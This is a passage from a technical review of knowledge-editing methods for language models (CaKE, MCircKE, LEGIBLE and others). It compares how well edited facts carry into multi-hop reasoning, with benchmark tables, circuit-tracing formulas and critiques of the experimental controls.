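ACE's advertised gain of 37 points on Qwen3-8B is relative to PMET. AlphaEdit, which appears only in the appendix, comes within 13 points of the main version of ACE. All these scores are for questions that the unedited model already answered reliably, with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. On GPT-J, when only one fact in the chain had changed, MEMIT (64.3%) and PMET (49.3%) both outscored the main version of ACE (45.3%). ACE's advantage on GPT-J came from cases with two or more edits.

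The link between the diagnosis and the edit is also unclear. Yang, Fan and colleagues place GPT-J's query neurons in layers 16 to 18 and its value neurons in layers 28 to 30, although the model has only 28 layers. They report editing layers 3 to 8 and 26 to 28. PMET already edits layers 3 to 8, so on GPT-J the method amounts to PMET with three more layers near the output. Those layers seem to help, since extending PMET to nine layers raised its score only to 38.3%. However, they don't compare their selection with other late layers.

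### Training text that makes the model use the fact

CaKE uses the circuit to design training text, and training determines which weights change. For example, to change PersonX's citizenship from Switzerland to Japan, the training text includes plain statements of the new fact and two kinds of exercise.

In one kind of test question, the prompt introduces three people in red, blue and green clothes and asks for the citizenship of the person in green, who is PersonX. The model has to work out who is in green before it can recall the citizenship, so it needs the new fact in its later layers. In the other kind, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the question is on which page PersonX's country appears. The model has to recall "Japan" early enough to use it in another step. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, which keeps the facts needed for the test questions out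 of the training text.

The researchers then use LoRA to fine-tune every layer of the model on this text. The most informative comparison is with LoRA trained on the plain facts. The scores are for multi-hop questions, on counterfactual edits (MQuAKE-CF) and on real changes (MQuAKE-T):

| Model | Method | Counterfactual edits | Real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | ROME | 17.6% | 8.4% |
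| | IFMET, re-implemented | 23.2% | 46.1% |
| | LoRA | 27.6% | 66.0% |
| | CaKE | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | ROME | 10.7% | 17.7% |
| | IFMET, re-implemented | 25.7% | 52.8% |
| | LoRA | 24.9% | 28.6% |
| | CaKE | 61.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | LoRA | 53.2% | 90.6% |
| | CaKE | 65.4% | 94.6% |

On the smaller models, the exercises more than doubled LoRA's score on counterfactual edits. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage shrank to 12 points on counterfactual edits and 4 points on real changes. Larger models may need less help to use a new fact, though the evidence comes from a single model. CaKE also trains on more text per fact, and a comparison with the same amount of ordinary text would show how much the design of the exercises contributes.

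In one case, the researchers edited models to make the baseball player Eddie Mathews a British citizen, then asked for the capital of his country. The model edited with CaKE answered "London", the one edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow", and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered "Birmingham". Birmingham is a British city, so AlphaEdit's change may have reached the second step too weakly to produce the right answer. Consistent with this, the signal for the bridge entity at the last token was much stronger after CaKE than after AlphaEdit or MEMIT.

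On four standard benchmarks of general ability, models edited with CaKE stayed within about one point of their original scores or improved. These benchmarks don't cover facts close to the edited ones.

### How MCircKE finds a circuit

Zhao and colleagues' method, MCircKE, makes the most direct use of a circuit. For each edit, it traces a circuit and then trains only the components in that circuit. To find the circuit, it uses two prompts that differ only in their subject. In their example, the clean prompt asks for the head of state of the country of citizenship of Fernando Santos, the Portuguese football coach, and the corrupted prompt asks the same about Lionel Messi.

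An edge in this circuit connects the output of one component to the input of another. Swapping an edge's activation between the two runs and measuring the change in the model's output gives the edge's exact importance, but this takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates the result for all edges at once from gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change after a very small change in each activation.

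A single gradient can be misleading when a component is saturated, meaning that further increases in its activation have no effect. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages gradients over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

$$\phi(e) \approx \left(x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right) \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\left(x(k/m)\right)}{\partial x_e}$$

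Here $x_e$ is the activation that edge $e$ carries, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss computed from the model's output, and $x(k/m)$ is an input $k/m$ of the way from the corrupted prompt's embeddings to the clean prompt's. Zhao and colleagues use $m = 5$.

Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an edge's activation up to 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, the true effect is 1. The single-gradient method scores the edge 0 because the gradient at 2 is zero. With five steps, the activation takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, which gives $\phi = 2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. More steps would bring the estimate closer to 1 but require more computation.

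The circuit consists of the $K$ edges with the largest scores, ignoring their sign:

$$\mathcal{C}(K) = \text{top-}K \left\{ e \in \mathcal{E} \;:\; |\phi(e)| \right\}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all edges. $K$ is 4,000 for GPT-2 Large, 10,000 for GPT-2 XL and 5,000 for GPT-J. For every weight matrix $W$ in the circuit, MCircKE then trains a low-rank update,

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

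where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, with $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 8$. All other matrices stay frozen. The training text contains only the new fact as a direct statement.

This is a component-level circuit, not an attribution graph built from transcoder features. Its nodes are whole MLPs and the projections inside attention heads. The circuit shows that one component affects another, but not what concept passes between them. Unlike the standard attribution graph, which treats attention patterns as fixed, EAP-IG includes edges into the projections that determine where a head attends, so it can detect errors in attention. MCircKE's results can't show whether a feature-level graph would guide an edit equally well.

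### Results for MCircKE

Zhao and colleagues made counterfactual edits from MQuAKE one at a time:

| Model | Questions | LoRA | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Edited fact | 48.9% | 53.0% | 71.7% | 64.9% |
| | Multi-hop | 24.1% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Edited fact | 52.9% | 61.5% | 76.7% | 73.9% |
| | Multi-hop | 25.6% | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | Edited fact | 47.6% | 52.5% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
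| | Multi-hop | 9.8% | 23.2% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Edited fact | 35.9% | 85.8% | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| | Multi-hop | 31.2% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

MCircKE had the best multi-hop score on all four models. Its lead over CaKE was 15 points on GPT-2 Large, 8 on GPT-2 XL and 3 on GPT-J. On GPT-2 Large, most of the lead came from two-hop questions, where MCircKE scored 67.9% and CaKE scored 37.0%. On four-hop questions, MCircKE scored 41.5% and CaKE scored 40.4%.

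The lead widens again to 11 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but CaKE's score there looks unusually low. It is 4 points behind ROME, whereas in Yao, Fang and colleagues' tests on a similar benchmark, CaKE scored 63.1% and ROME 8.8%. Their tests used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which may account for part of the difference. Scores also vary widely between papers. For ROME on GPT-J, four papers report multi-hop accuracies of 7.4%, 18.1%, 23.2% and 35.0%, depending on the questions and prompts. Zhao and colleagues also leave IFMET and ACE out of their comparison, so the four circuit-based methods can't be ranked.

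Adding CaKE's exercises to MCircKE's training text barely changed its overall multi-hop score on GPT-2 XL (49.4%) and lowered it slightly on GPT-2 Large (47.3%). The exercises did improve recall of the edited fact on both models.

Some evidence also suggests that the edits work through the bridge entity. When the edited fact was the first step, the new bridge entity's median rank among all tokens at the last layer improved from 1,072 to 34. A comparison with ROME or plain LoRA would show whether this improvement is specific to circuit-guided training.

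### Does the circuit deserve the credit?

The main evidence for the circuit is a control on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, in which Zhao and colleagues trained different parts of the model:

| Part trained | Edited fact | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.17% | 67.73% |
| All edges | 61.40% | 39.30% |
| MLPs only | 58.85% | 26.00% |
| Random edges, same number | 26.35% | 15.13% |

The scores for the circuit and for all edges closely match MCircKE's and LoRA's two-hop results in the main test, so these cases are probably all two-hop questions, the type on which MCircKE does best.

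The MLP row most strongly supports the idea that edits have to reach the components that pass facts along. When only the MLPs were trained, the model stored the edited fact almost as well as when everything was trained, but used it much less often in two-hop questions. This also suggests a limit to IFMET and ACE, which edit only MLPs. Hase and colleagues found that tracing helped little in choosing where to edit, but they didn't test multi-hop questions, and location may matter more for those.

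The random control is harder to interpret. It mostly failed to store the edited fact, so its low multi-hop score is weak evidence about how the model carries facts into later reasoning. Its poor performance is also surprising. A random set of 4,000 edges has 8,000 ends, or about ten for each of GPT-2 Large's 720 attention heads and 36 MLPs. If MCircKE trains every component that a selected edge touches, random edges should make nearly the whole model trainable and perform about as well as training all edges, but they scored 24 points lower on multi-hop questions. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this difference or report how much of the model stays frozen with the real circuit. A better control would train randomly chosen components of the same type, number and depth as those in the circuit.

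A second problem is that MCircKE finds the circuit with the same kind of question it is later scored on. For each case, the researchers join the original facts into one chained prompt, trace the circuit on it, train the components, and then test the edited model on the same chain of facts. The prompt doesn't contain the new answer, but it does reveal which chain of reasoning the edited fact will be used in. Someone who corrects a fact in practice doesn't know which questions people will ask about it. The relevant test would trace the circuit on one chain and score the edit on others. For example, it could trace the circuit on a question about the head of state of Santos's country and then ask for that country's capital.

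Such a test might succeed, because Zhao and colleagues found that 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large shared many more components than random sets of the same size. They suggest reusing circuits to save computation. If a reused circuit worked as well as a new one, this would answer the objection but also mean that the method depends more on a general route for two-hop questions than on a diagnosis of each fact.

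The choice of $K$ is a smaller concern. On GPT-2 Large, the researchers tried values from 100 to 4,000. With 100 to 300 edges, the model recalled about 62% of the edited facts but answered only about 25% of four-hop questions. Scores levelled off after about 2,000 edges, so the exact value makes little difference between 2,000 and 4,000. Training all edges gave much worse results, so performance must fall somewhere between 4,000 edges and the full model's roughly 800,000 (counted from its architecture), a range the sweep doesn't cover. Zhao and colleagues show no similar sweep for GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, and they don't mention choosing $K$ on cases outside the test set.

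These choices matter most on GPT-J, where a different $K$ or training setting could plausibly account for a 3-point lead over CaKE. CaKE scores nearly as high without tracing a circuit for each fact. On the largest GPT model tested, then, knowing how two-hop reasoning works in general was almost as useful as mapping the circuit for each edit.

The experiments also cover only single edits. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that many edits might interfere with one another if they share attention heads, and the overlap between circuits makes this more likely. Using single edits also weakens the locality test. Scores on MMLU and a common-sense benchmark changed by no more than 0.24 points, but a single ROME edit changed them by no more than 0.41, so these benchmarks hardly distinguish the methods. Neither benchmark tests other facts about the edited subject.

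Another result suggests that multi-hop scores can overstate how well a model reasons with a new fact. On real changes from MQuAKE-T, GPT-2 Large scored 98.9% with MCircKE, 40.3% with CaKE and 5.2% with ROME. The MCircKE score is surprisingly high for a model with 774 million parameters, which would also need to have nearly all the other facts in the chains right. But most of these edits name a new office-holder, and when a question ends with that office, the right answer is the name that was just edited in. A model that had only become more likely to produce that name would also answer correctly, so a later re-test of CaKE used questions whose answers had never appeared in training.

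## Correcting how a fact is represented between reasoning steps

A model can store both facts that a two-hop question needs, work out the bridge entity that links them, and still answer incorrectly. The failure then occurs between the two steps, because the second step needs the bridge entity in a usable form and at a layer where the model can still retrieve the second fact. Researchers first tried to repair this during inference. More recent work changes how fine-tuning stores a fact so that later reasoning steps can use it.

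### Repairs at run time

The simplest repair is to give the model the missing bridge entity. Given the prompt "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", GPT-2 Small has to work out that the reef is the Great Barrier Reef. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, turned that name into a vector and added it to the output of one attention layer:

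$$\tilde a^{\ell} = a^{\ell} + \tau \sum_{t} u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the column of the output matrix for token $t$ of the name, and $\tau$ sets the strength. The probability of "Australia" rose by 189%.

They tried 15 strengths at every layer and report the best combination for each model and dataset, not for each question. They report average changes in probability, not how many wrong answers became right. On 106 handwritten prompts, the right answer's probability rose by 45% in GPT-2 Small and 68% in GPT-2 Large. On 1,000 generated prompts, it rose by 424% in Small and 204% in Large. Injecting random common words instead changed the probability by −17% to +18%, so the content of the injected name mattered.

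The 424% increase is small in absolute terms. GPT-2 Small started with an average probability of 0.09% on those prompts, so the increase brings it to only about 0.45%. The average was even lower (0.07%) when the prompt named the bridge entity, so the model probably didn't know most of these facts.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found a repair that doesn't require knowing the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step of a two-step question. They collected two-hop questions that a model got wrong although it answered each step correctly on its own. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity, John Lennon, usually appeared in early layers at the last token of "Imagine", and the final answer appeared in later layers at the last token of the prompt. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared in later layers on average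 when the model failed. The second step might therefore start too late, in layers that don't hold the fact it needs.

To test this, they recorded one token's state at a later layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted that state at the same token in an earlier layer. This technique, called back-patching, lets the model apply its earlier layers a second time, to a more processed state.

| Model | Failed questions | Corrected by patching the end of the first step | Corrected by patching the last token |
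|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

A question counts as corrected if back-patching between any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell which pair worked. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not a practical way to run a model, and they expect written step-by-step reasoning to work far better. Their result is more useful as a diagnosis, because many of these models had the facts they needed and rerunning part of the computation was enough to combine them.

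### Why standard multi-hop scores hid the problem

Fine-tuning a model on a new fact often produces the same kind of failure, but it barely shows up on the usual benchmarks. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes this to the mix of questions in those benchmarks. For example, one edit makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. To name the official language of her country, the model must first use the new fact and then recall something it already knew about Latvia. Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia" after ordinary fine-tuning and "Russian" after CaKE, which adds exercises designed to make the model use the new fact.

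In other questions, the edited fact comes last, so the correct answer is the edited name itself. These made up 241 of the 300 two-hop questions (80%) in the standard MQuAKE test for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 71% on the whole test but only 30% on a separate set of 213 questions in which the edited fact comes first and the answer is never the edited name.

On these 213 questions, CaKE did about as well as fine-tuning on the fact and six paraphrases. It scored 27%, 34% and 31% on the three models tested, and fine-tuning scored 30% on each. CaKE's large advantage in its original paper therefore may not reflect better reasoning with new facts. Shi reports that CaKE's gains over fine-tuning came entirely from questions whose answers appeared in CaKE's training text. Shi did not re-test MCircKE, whose near-perfect score on real changes raised the same suspicion.

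The standard score, by contrast, understates AlphaEdit's performance. AlphaEdit scored 10% to 19% on the standard test, far below CaKE, but 46% to 53% on the 213 questions, well above CaKE. Like PMET's edits to early layers, AlphaEdit's edits rarely work for the second step, whose subject the question doesn't name. When only the second fact had been edited, models edited with AlphaEdit answered just 6% to 12% of questions correctly.

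### What the second step reads

Shi's diagnosis concerns the model's state at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". The model has to use this state in the next step to look up a fact about the country. To find out which layers matter, Shi took unedited models and replaced this state, one layer at a time, with the model's state when it reads the bridge entity's name in the neutral sentence "This is about [name]".

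In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the entity between layers 2 and 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%. Writing the entity's name into the question raised it to 34%, so the insertion achieved up to half of that gain. Inserting the entity in late layers had little effect. The scores were low partly because Shi chose the questions without checking that the model knew the second fact.

In a different test, Shi found when the model stops using the bridge entity by blocking all later tokens from attending to it from a given layer onward. Blocking from layer 22 preserved 86% of the originally correct answers, and blocking from layer 24 preserved 99%. The second step in this 28-layer model therefore starts using the bridge entity fairly early and finishes around layer 24.

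Shi then measured what fine-tuning had put there. Let $h_t$ be the edited model's state at the bridge in layer $t$, and $e_t(o)$ the original model's state in the same layer when it reads the name of the new entity $o$. The distance between them is

$$D_t = \frac{\left\| h_t - e_t(o) \right\|^2}{\left\| e_t(o) \right\|^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the two states are identical. If the target were (3, 4) and the bridge's state were (0, 5), the distance would be (9 + 1)/25 = 0.4.

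At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance between the model's state at the bridge and the new entity was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. The edited models could output the new fact, but this state had moved slightly further away. After fine-tuning, it was still closer to the old entity than to the new one in 62% of questions, down from 77% before the edit.

Replacing that state was enough to correct many answers. On one wording of the 213 questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 21% and 28% after the various kinds of fine-tuning. When Shi inserted the original model's state for the new entity at the bridge, the scores rose to 54% and 55%. With the same change, Llama-3-8B scored between 35% and 45%, and Qwen3-8B between 45% and 51%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave scores of at most 20%.

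Shi concludes that fine-tuning leaves the second step intact. The results support a slightly weaker claim. The same insertion in the unedited Qwen2.5-7B gave 68%, so fine-tuning seems to have done some damage elsewhere too. The patch also supplies the identity of the new entity, so it tests whether the edited model can use that entity, not whether the edited model already contained the information.

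This diagnosis comes from inserting states and blocking attention, not from an attribution graph. Like causal tracing for ROME, it gives one range of layers per model, but it also specifies what the edit should write there.

### Training the bridge to match the entity

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds this target to ordinary fine-tuning. For each relation, the model itself supplies a noun for the answer, such as "country of citizenship". Shi turns this into short descriptions $d(s)$ of the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". Training then pulls the state at the end of each description towards the original model's reading of the new entity:

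$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\left\| h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \right\|^2}{\left\| e_t(o) \right\|^2}$$

This is the distance $D_t$ again, averaged over the descriptions. By itself, it could also move the bridge for other people towards Latvia. A second term therefore takes three other subjects $s'$ of the same relation and penalizes any movement away from their original states, which carry the superscript 0:

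$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{s' \in S'} \frac{\left\| h_t(d(s')) - h_t^{0}(d(s')) \right\|^2}{\left\| h_t^{0}(d(s')) \right\|^2}$$

The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} \right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on the new fact and its paraphrases, and $w = 3$. The training text contains no multi-hop questions.

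Shi uses the attention-blocking test to choose the layer $t$, taking the earliest layer from which blocking attention to the bridge still preserves at least 90% of correct answers. This gives layer 24 for Qwen2.5-7B, 18 for Llama-3-8B and 26 for Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen2.5-7B at layer 10, where reading begins, let the state drift away again, to a distance of 0.56 by layer 24. Training at layer 24 kept the distance at 0.16 and also moved the earlier layers in the right direction. Accuracy was 62% to 71% with the late layer and 57% to 59% with the early one, which is still nearly twice the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

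### Results after an edit

The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. The first row gives the unedited models' accuracy on the same chains with the original facts. The last column gives the share of neighbouring facts (the same relation for other subjects) that remained intact after editing.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | – |
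| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% | 26–42% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% | 25–39% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% | 93–99% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% | 46–66% |

LEGIBLE was roughly twice as accurate as fine-tuning and CaKE on every model. It was also more accurate than the models were with their original facts, although this comparison isn't exact because the edited questions have different bridge entities and answers. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, it scored 78%, compared with 61% for the original facts and 42% for CaKE.

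The scoring is lenient, since an answer counts if the right name appears anywhere in a short output to either of two wordings of the question. Shi also tried a stricter rule that requires the answer in the first clause and rejects any output that mentions the bridge entity or the old answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the order stayed the same under this rule, with LEGIBLE at 50%, the original facts at 35% and CaKE at 14%.

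Locality is LEGIBLE's main weakness. A single edit changed the models' answers on between a third and about half of the neighbouring facts they had answered correctly, whereas AlphaEdit changed at most 7%. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B, protecting 30 neighbours instead of three raised the share of these answers that stayed the same from 64% to 80%, but lowered the standard multi-hop score by a few points. The locality tests cover other subjects and unrelated facts, but not other facts about the edited subject, which ROME edits often disturbed in HalluEditBench.

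The Compositionality I questions in RippleEdits also use the edited fact first. LEGIBLE answered 49% to 63% of them, and CaKE 29% to 31%.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), who originally called this kind of failure the "two-hop curse", tested it further in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In their hardest test, they taught models pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact and combine the two in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Training the first fact in each pair into lower layers and the second into higher ones didn't help.

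In an easier version, only the first fact was invented. They taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that language. The model answered about 20% of such questions, even though it knew about 65% of the second facts. Shi used this version, with 1,380 questions and 20 invented facts trained together at a time:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
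|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Question names the real entity | 67% | 66% |

The gain is large, but LEGIBLE depends on the model already having a useful representation of the bridge entity. If the entity is also new, as Hay was, the model learns almost nothing about it from reading its name, so there may be no good target to copy. Shi reports no test on the fully invented version.

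All the evidence for LEGIBLE comes from a preprint by a single author, Shi, who also ran the competing methods. In the MQuAKE tests, Shi gave each edit its own set of LoRA weights (an adapter) and evaluated each edit separately. The results therefore don't show how well one model would retain hundreds of successive edits.

### Which part of the target matters

LEGIBLE could have worked simply because it adds a strong training signal at a useful token. To test this, Shi kept the layer, strength, descriptions and protected neighbours the same and changed only the target:

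| Target for the bridge's state | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Original model's state when it reads the new entity | 62–71% |
| State while repeating the new entity's name | 49–67% |
| Original model's state with the new fact in the prompt | 25–32% |
| New entity's input embedding (its vector before the first layer) | 25–27% |
| New entity's output embedding (the direction that raises its logit) | 22–23% |
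| State when reading an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

This is a better control than most weight-editing papers provide, because every version changes the same place with the same method. The result also explains why two losses proposed by Balesni and colleagues failed. One pushed the bridge entity's representation towards its input embedding and the other trained it to predict the entity's name, but neither produced the representation that later layers normally use.

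Shi's control suggests that the target's content can matter even when the location is flexible, as the location was in Wang and Veitch's tests with random attention heads. The control doesn't include training at random tokens, so it can't show how much the choice of the bridge token contributes.

### Rewriting a fact the model already knows

The experiments above mostly insert false facts. Shi also tested LEGIBLE on native errors, using true facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew but couldn't reliably use in two-hop questions. The training rewrote only the first fact. The test questions combined it with second facts whose relations had never appeared in training, and described the bridge entity in wording that was also new.

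LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 75% to 89% on 203 questions for which the model had learned both facts. It corrected 37 of the 50 answers that had been wrong, but made 10 of the other 153 wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered accuracy to 57%. LEGIBLE also had much smaller side effects than after a false edit, perhaps because a true fact conflicts less with the other facts the model has learned. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89% to 86%.

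This is a lasting repair of native errors in combining facts, and it carried over to questions outside the training text. The model could already state both facts, so this doesn't repair missing or false knowledge, and letting the model write out its reasoning might correct many of these errors without any training. A language model judged the answers. The main result used a separate adapter for each fact, and when Shi trained all 213 facts into one adapter, accuracy reached only 81%.

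The repair also had to be made fact by fact, even though the errors may have a common cause. Rewriting 120 facts of one relation barely changed the model's accuracy on that relation's other facts, which went from 54% to 56%. Shi also looked for a single linear transformation that would turn the state at the bridge into the state for reading the entity, but one fitted to half of a set of authors didn't help with the other half.

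Shi argues that these facts fail because the model stores them as answers to output. On 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, the author was among the logit lens's ten most likely tokens in 78% of cases when the prompt asked for the author directly. At the bridge of a two-hop question, the author was among the top ten in at most 0.1% of cases across layers 8 to 26. This is weak evidence that the author is absent there, because Biran and colleagues often found bridge entities with Patchscopes in early layers where they were not among the logit lens's top words.

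### Other explanations

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that models fail to reason with memorized facts because fine-tuning stores them in layers that the reasoning doesn't use. They taught models facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models learned at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them. Copying the first entity's state from one layer to another raised these scores to between 18% and 54%. Copying from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best.

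Dai and colleagues' patch copies the model's own state and doesn't supply the new bridge entity, so it is better evidence than Shi's that the edited model already contains usable information. Their scores are upper limits because they chose the layers that worked best. On Qwen2.5-7B, copying the state raised accuracy on the biomedical questions from 12% to 50%. Inserting the state from an unrelated fact gave 19%, and asking the model to reason in writing gave 39%.

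Dai and colleagues turned the diagnosis into a training method called LRSD, which pulls the subject's state halfway through the model towards its state three quarters of the way through. LRSD nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20% in two Llama models. But in Shi's tests, it scored only 11% to 25% on the 213 questions and preserved at most 16% of neighbouring facts. The results may differ because Dai and colleagues taught the models both facts in each chain, whereas Shi edited the first and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second.

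Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, locate the problem in the second step. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and many two-hop questions, but kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training. The model learned to use those facts as a first step, but it almost never managed to use them as a second step, even when it had formed the bridge entity correctly.

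Direct questions may train the upper layers to do the wrong task. The lower layers have already found the answer to a direct question, so the upper layers only need to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up a fact about the bridge entity, which they never learned to do for these facts. A linear transformation could reproduce the upper layers' work almost perfectly on direct questions, but much less well on two-hop questions.

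Their remedy is a looped architecture, in which the upper four layers share weights with the lower four so that the second step can reuse what the model learned for direct questions. On the invented facts, accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when two-hop training left out only the second fact, and to 84% when it left out both. This method changes the model's design, so it isn't a way to repair an existing model. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, change the training data instead. They argue that a model can learn two facts through separate features that never connect, and they restore the connection in synthetic tests by also training the model to map each bridge entity to itself.

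These explanations overlap with an earlier suggestion by Balesni and colleagues that a model learns the bridge entity as an output of one fact but needs it as an input to the next. They may also describe different failures, since Shi's account fits a new first fact followed by a familiar second one, while that of Zhang, Wang and colleagues applies when the model has never used the second fact in a chain. The MQuAKE questions that end in the edited fact can't show whether fine-tuning causes the latter failure, because a model can answer them just by favouring the new name. A better test would edit the second fact and include similar questions to which the new name is the wrong answer.
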